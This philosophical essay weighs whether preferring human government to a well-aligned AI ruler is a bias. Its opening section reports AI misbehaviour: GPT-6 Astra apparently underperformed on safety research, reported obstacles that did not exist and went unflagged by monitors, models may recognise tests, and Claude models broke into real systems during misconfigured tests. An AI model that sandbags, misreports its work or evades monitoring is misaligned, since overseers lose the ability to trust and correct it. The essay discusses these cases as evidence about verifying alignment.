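Nobody has tested an AI as a permanent ruler, but developers do try to establish whether their current models are aligned. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers report that it made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change.

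The reviewers' main reason for reassurance wouldn't apply to an AI ruler. A model that can't do much harm may be safe whatever its aims, but an AI that commands the police and the army can do a great deal of harm. Its safety would have to depend on its aims, which the reviewers found hardest to confirm.

Part of the difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It concludes that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". People would ordinarily call a 3 per cent chance very unlikely, but with the values in Ben's example, it would be enough to make someone who cares only about results choose human rule.

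thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a different problem. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when their model GPT-6 Astra worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra met about 16 per cent of the hidden marking criteria when the purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when it was safety research. In most of the sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

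Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, says there is no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. He suggests that it found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. Even if he is right, Astra's behaviour changed for a reason its developers had to work out afterwards. An AI government that quietly did worse work on laws it disliked could be hard to catch.

Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly. The cases are therefore better evidence about oversight than about whether Claude had bad aims. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts,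 found only three of the four. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

On the evidence available in late 2026, a person can give a powerful AI less than a 97 per cent chance of being aligned without being prejudiced. That evidence doesn't show that Ben's 5 per cent is the right number for a future AI ruler, and methods of checking alignment may improve a great deal before anyone could build one.

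Some people who work on alignment think well of current models but have serious doubts about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub considers choosing between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after extended reflection and what a typical human would want, and finds it a close call but would probably pick Claude. evhub is also very worried about aligning future systems. Someone with both views could think highly of an AI's values and still oppose giving any AI permanent power.

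### Why reasonable doubt still doesn't answer the question

Ben's doubt is relevant to whether anyone should hand power to an AI in 2026. It is a reason to wait, test and keep the decision reversible, but it doesn't affect which world would be better if the AI really were aligned.

The difference between these two questions will matter more if verification improves. Suppose researchers find a way to establish an AI's aims, and Ben comes to accept that a particular AI is aligned. If he was right that he cares only about results, he should support it. Ana's objection and the debunker's question about where it came from would both be as strong as before.

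## If people do accept the stipulation, is the remaining preference a bias?

Suppose Ana passes every check. She gives the AI no chance of going wrong, and her answer doesn't change when the story makes misaligned rule less terrible. She still scores human rule at 100 and AI rule at 90. Risk can't explain this preference, so the debunker now has a judgement to explain away as a bias.

But a bias and a real value would both lead Ana to choose human rule, so we can't tell from her choice alone which is responsible. Perhaps she rightly objects to domination, or to ranking below somebody. The debunker has to find cases where the bias and the value would lead to different answers, and see which answers she gives. Both may also contribute to her preference. She needs more than 30 extra points to choose human rule, so if bias supplied 15 of her 40 extra points, the other 25 would not be enough,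 and without the bias she would choose the AI by 90 to 85.

### Would anyone leave a good AI government?

Everyone who reads the President Claude story lives under human rule and may favour it for that reason. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. They cite a survey in which California electricity customers, some with a much more reliable supply than others, chose between six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable power chose to keep their service, and 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the others had. Among the customers with unreliable power, 58 per cent chose to keep theirs and 6 per cent chose the reliable service.

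A simple way to look for this bias is to swap the starting point. EA Forum's *The reversal test* gives the example of the experience machine, philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that could give you any experiences you wanted. Many philosophers think our reluctance to plug in shows that we want more from life than pleasant experiences. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene separately suggested asking people to imagine that they were already connected and to say whether they would unplug. They guessed that most people would refuse to unplug, and later experiments have largely supported this.

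For AI rule, the swapped story could describe a country that a well-aligned AI has governed for 200 years. Readers would say whether the country should change to human rule that works as well as the best elected governments today. The AI would offer the change only once, so that the citizens don't already hold final authority.

Three people who all prefer human rule today might answer differently. Suppose Ana has no status quo bias, but Dev and Eve give extra points to whichever system is already in place.

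| Person | Points for human rule itself | Points for the system in place | Choice if humans rule now | Choice if the AI rules now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 0 | Human rule, 100 to 90 | Human rule, 100 to 90 |
| Dev | 0 | 35 | Human rule, 95 to 90 | AI rule, 125 to 60 |
| Eve | 40 | 20 | Human rule, 120 to 90 | AI rule, 110 to 100 |

Status quo bias can't explain why Ana would leave the AI, since it would have made her stay. Dev would stay, and his original preference was only status quo bias. Eve would also stay, but she values human rule as much as Ana does and would choose it by 100 to 90 if neither system were in place. So if people say they would keep the AI, that doesn't prove their preference for human rule was only a bias.

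An interviewer could distinguish Dev from Eve by asking how good the AI's government would have to be before they preferred it. Under human rule, Dev's threshold is 95 and Eve's is 120. Under AI rule, Dev's is 25 and Eve's is 80. Averaging a person's two thresholds and subtracting the 60 points for the results of human rule gives the value they place on human rule itself, which is zero for Dev and 40 for Eve. People who answered both questions might try to sound consistent, so it would be safer to give each story to a different randomly chosen group and compare the averages.

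Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch tried a similar swap with everyday decisions. In their survey, described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, about 4,000 people considered a scenario such as a bank loan or a traffic fine. The survey randomly assigned them a human or an algorithm to make the decision, gave them information about both, and let them switch. Of the people who started with the algorithm, 62 per cent kept it, while 42 per cent of those who started with the human switched to the algorithm. Starting with the algorithm therefore raised the share of people who chose it by 20 percentage points.

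An effect of that size could decide a close vote on AI government, but it probably couldn't produce a landslide by itself. People could also overcome it. When the human had a high error rate and the algorithm a low one, 72 per cent of the people who started with the human switched to the algorithm. The effect worked in both directions, so people who grew up under an AI ruler might defend it just because they were used to it.

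Keeping the current form of government can also be reasonable. After 200 years of AI rule, nobody would know how to run a ministry, and learning might take decades of bad government. Installing an AI ruler would be disruptive too. These difficulties of switching affect the thresholds exactly as status quo bias does, so the interviewer would confuse the two. Promises cause the same problem. If people had moved to the AI's country because its founders promised that the AI would always protect them, ending its rule would break that promise. Installing an AI in a democracy might break a promise that citizens would always have a vote.

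A third group could avoid both problems by saying which of two distant planets is better off, one ruled by humans or one ruled by the AI. Neither planet has to switch, so nobody goes through a transition or breaks a promise. Human rule would still be more familiar. The order of the descriptions might also matter, so the interviewer should vary it. In research on public-sector hiring, described in University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, some people judged AI recruiters before human ones and others judged them in the opposite order.

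### More popular control, or less?

Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test for quantities that can go up or down. Some people think that raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Most of them would also think that lowering it would be bad. People who hold both views must believe that our present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few levels can have that property, so Bostrom and Ord ask these people to explain why ours does. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

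Citizens' control over their government is a useful quantity to vary because it can go up or down. The final authority AIs hold is the more obvious choice, but it is zero today and can't go lower. An AI ruler would reduce citizens' control to nothing. If Ana would like citizens to have more control than they do now, such as a binding vote on every budget, assuming the budgets turned out just as well, then she isn't treating today's amount as special. If she wouldn't, she has to explain why less control and more control would both be worse.

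She might answer that people have better things to do than read budgets. That is fair, but it suggests that she cares less about how much control citizens have than about whether they have the final say, which they have in a democracy and would lose under the AI.

Bostrom and Ord admit that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, and losing all control is one. They also designed it for judgements about overall consequences, whereas Ana agrees that the AI's results would be better. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think, and that they overlooked a way of meeting its burden of proof.

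In their double reversal test, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Years later the poison disappears, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if healthy people had taken the therapy, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that giving it to healthy people would have been good too.

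To apply this to government, imagine an incurable infection that clouds people's judgement so badly that elected governments would fail. A well-aligned AI takes over and, despite the infection, governs about as well as humans used to. Decades later the infection dies out. The AI can now govern much better than humans ever did, and humans can govern as well as before. Someone who would keep the AI has some reason to think that a healthy country should install one. But if they would restore human rule, their preference for it isn't merely a preference for the status quo.

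People will find this case harder than the poisoned water, because nobody gains from adding poison, but many people think leaders should give back emergency powers. If the AI had promised to step down when the infection ended, even Dev, who sees no value in human rule itself, might think it should keep its word. The story should therefore say that nobody made such a promise.

Transition costs could mislead us in the other direction. Bostrom and Ord think people who decide against reversing the change have already taken such costs into account. But a person may want to keep the AI only because training new politicians would take a generation. That is no reason to install an AI in a country that already has good politicians.

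### Is it wrong to be on the humans' side?

Someone who would leave the AI might still be favouring their own species. Bernard Williams defends a loyalty of this kind in *The Human Prejudice*. He thinks humans are more important to us, though not to the universe, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything is important. Critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists who have had to justify themselves have usually made further claims, such as that another race is less intelligent, whereas we need no further reason to send help to a burning building than that there are human beings inside.

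Williams admits that this doesn't prove the attitude isn't a prejudice. But critics who want us to value rationality or self-awareness instead have to say why those qualities matter. If they answer that we care about those qualities, Williams replies that we care about human beings too.

He then imagines benevolent and reasonable aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that they do need to run these societies themselves, and that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a slogan like "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we give people special consideration for being human. He then supposes the aliens decide that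 things here will never improve until we are gone. Collaborators might have to agree with them, and Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Peter Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer compares loyalty to our species with loyalty to a tribe. The economist Tyler Cowen raised the question again in an interview, *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (Cowen, 2023). Singer said he would side with the aliens if they were wiser than us, gave full weight to human interests and had correctly worked out that a better world required us to go. Cowen would still side with the humans.

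The philosopher Julian Savulescu suggests that we could resist out of self-interest even if morality favoured the aliens. Grau, who defends Williams, objects that this does not meet the challenge, which was to justify resistance morally without appealing to our humanity. Grau also doubts that argument will ever fully settle the dispute. Williams thinks a moral theory is less credible if it would make us help the aliens, while Singer would accept the theory and help them.

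A well-aligned AI ruler asks much less of people than these aliens do. It doesn't remove anyone and needn't change their culture, so a reader who would resist the aliens might not object to the AI. Loyalty to humans may even favour the AI, just as a football fan who is loyal to the national team can still want a foreign coach, because the AI would serve humans better than their own leaders do.

*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) offers another reason to resist aliens. Its author would fight a fleet that planned to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, even if the aliens were conscious and more advanced than us. The author would do so because everyone has rights to life, liberty and property, not because the victims are human. The author would be most willing to accept AIs as our successors if they didn't replace us by force. On that view, it would matter how an AI ruler came to power.

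Another version of the alien story can separate loyalty to humans from a belief in self-government. Suppose that kind and competent humans rule a planet of aliens, who would govern themselves somewhat less well. Someone who only wants humans to be in charge has no reason to object. If Ana objects as strongly as she did to the AI, she values self-government for aliens as much as for humans.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has accused some effective altruists of speciesism. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and many want to delay advanced AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. The usual argument for delay is that extinction would destroy so much future value that lowering its probability even slightly matters more than getting AI's benefits sooner. Barnett thinks this argument works for an asteroid that would end civilisation. But he argues that AIs that replaced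 us could build their own civilisation, and that someone who gives equal weight to every being's welfare can't assume it would be worth less than ours. He concludes that the argument for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

Barnett agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, and that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing, for example, that AIs would not be conscious. Barnett's complaint is that advocates of delay rarely make that argument.

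Nobody replaces the humans in Ana's story, so she can't be accused of ignoring their successors' welfare. A utilitarian would call her preference for a world with worse results a mistake, but it shows a bias only if utilitarianism is true, which the debunker hasn't established.

*It's OK to be biased towards humans* accepts the word "bias" but denies that the bias is wrong. Its author thinks justifications have to stop somewhere, and is content to stop at human welfare. On this view, racism is wrong because it diminishes the dignity of other humans, and no similar objection applies to favouring humans over AIs. The author would still care about friendly aliens, and says future humans might one day choose to trust an AI with their future. So this defence supports people's right to make that choice but doesn't imply that they should always choose human rule.

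The word "bias" can mean caring more about some people than others, or it can mean making an error. Parents are biased towards their children in the first sense, without necessarily being mistaken about anything. A debunker has to show that Ana is biased in the second sense.

### Does the argument also discredit concern for suffering?

Suppose Ana would leave the AI's country and would also want the aliens to govern themselves. Neither status quo bias nor loyalty to humans explains those answers. The debunker could try another evolutionary explanation, that our ancestors lived among stronger individuals and those who resented control may have done better. This is speculative, but it fits all of Ana's answers, including her sympathy for the aliens.

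It is also open to Kahane's objection to Singer, because evolution probably gave us our horror of suffering too, and much of the case for AI rule rests on that horror. Williams makes the related point about Singer's ethics that our concern for suffering, including that of animals, is itself a human disposition, as the word "humane" suggests. On his view, nothing outside human life validates either that concern or our attachment to each other.

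A selective debunker needs to show that concern for everyone's welfare has a better source than instinct. Singer told Cowen that we evolved the capacity to reason, and that reason can lead us to conclusions we wouldn't have reached otherwise. Instinct makes us care about our own pain and our family's, but when we think about it, we see that a stranger's pain is just as bad. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured caring equally about strangers who could never help us in return, so reasoning seems to explain that belief better. The debunker can add that natural selection might, by contrast, favour a dislike of being controlled.

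Cowen doubts that we have a general faculty of reason that overrides instinct, because people who are very reasonable in one setting can do terrible things in another, for example as prison guards. But even if Singer is right about reason, his answer has two weaknesses.

Reasoning may take us from "my pain is bad" to "everyone's pain is bad", but the first belief may still come from evolution. Ana's belief could have developed in the same way. A small child hates taking orders, and may decide as an adult, after thinking about it, that strangers, foreigners and even aliens are entitled to run their own affairs. If reasoning justifies concern for everyone's welfare, even if that concern began with an evolved belief, it may justify concern for everyone's self-government too.

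Status quo bias would be a more selective explanation, because it doesn't threaten our concern for suffering or the case for AI rule. People who are used to malaria still want to be rid of it, and people in a world without malaria wouldn't vote to introduce it. Status quo bias is enough to explain the preference of people like Dev, but it doesn't explain why Ana would leave the AI. The debunker's other explanation does fit Ana, but it also threatens the case for AI rule.

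### Accepting only part of the description

Ana accepts everything in the story, but few people will. Finn believes that the AI is competent and has good aims now, but not that it always will. He gives it a 0.1 per cent chance of turning bad in any one year, or nearly 5 per cent over 50 years. If he scores that catastrophe at −1000 whenever it happens, 50 years of AI rule are worth about 37 to him. He also gives human rule 20 extra points, which brings its score to 80, so he chooses human rule.

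Human rule leads by 43 points, but a debunker can question only the 20 that Finn gives to human rule itself. The other 23 come from his doubt, and only evidence about AI could show that his doubt is mistaken. If the debunker talked him out of those 20 points, he would still choose human rule, by 60 to 37. If instead a proof that the AI would never change removed his doubt, he would choose the AI by 90 to 80.

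An interviewer needs a new way to measure Finn's 20 points. Finn might give something up for the dismissal button as insurance, even if only an aligned AI would obey it, because he could press it in the tenth year, while the AI was still good. The interviewer could instead ask him to compare the AI's first year with a year of human rule and ignore everything that happens later. His doubt would then lower the AI's score by only about one point. If he says the AI would have to score about 81 before he preferred it, nearly all of the difference between 81 and 60 is the value he places on human rule.

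Someone else might fully believe that the AI will stay good and be happy for it to rule for twenty years, but still object to it ruling forever. They may value people's freedom to change their minds. Or they may be in the habit of avoiding irreversible decisions, which is a good habit when decisions can turn out badly. Because they don't doubt the AI, their whole preference is open to debunking, but the debunker would still have to show that it comes from the habit.
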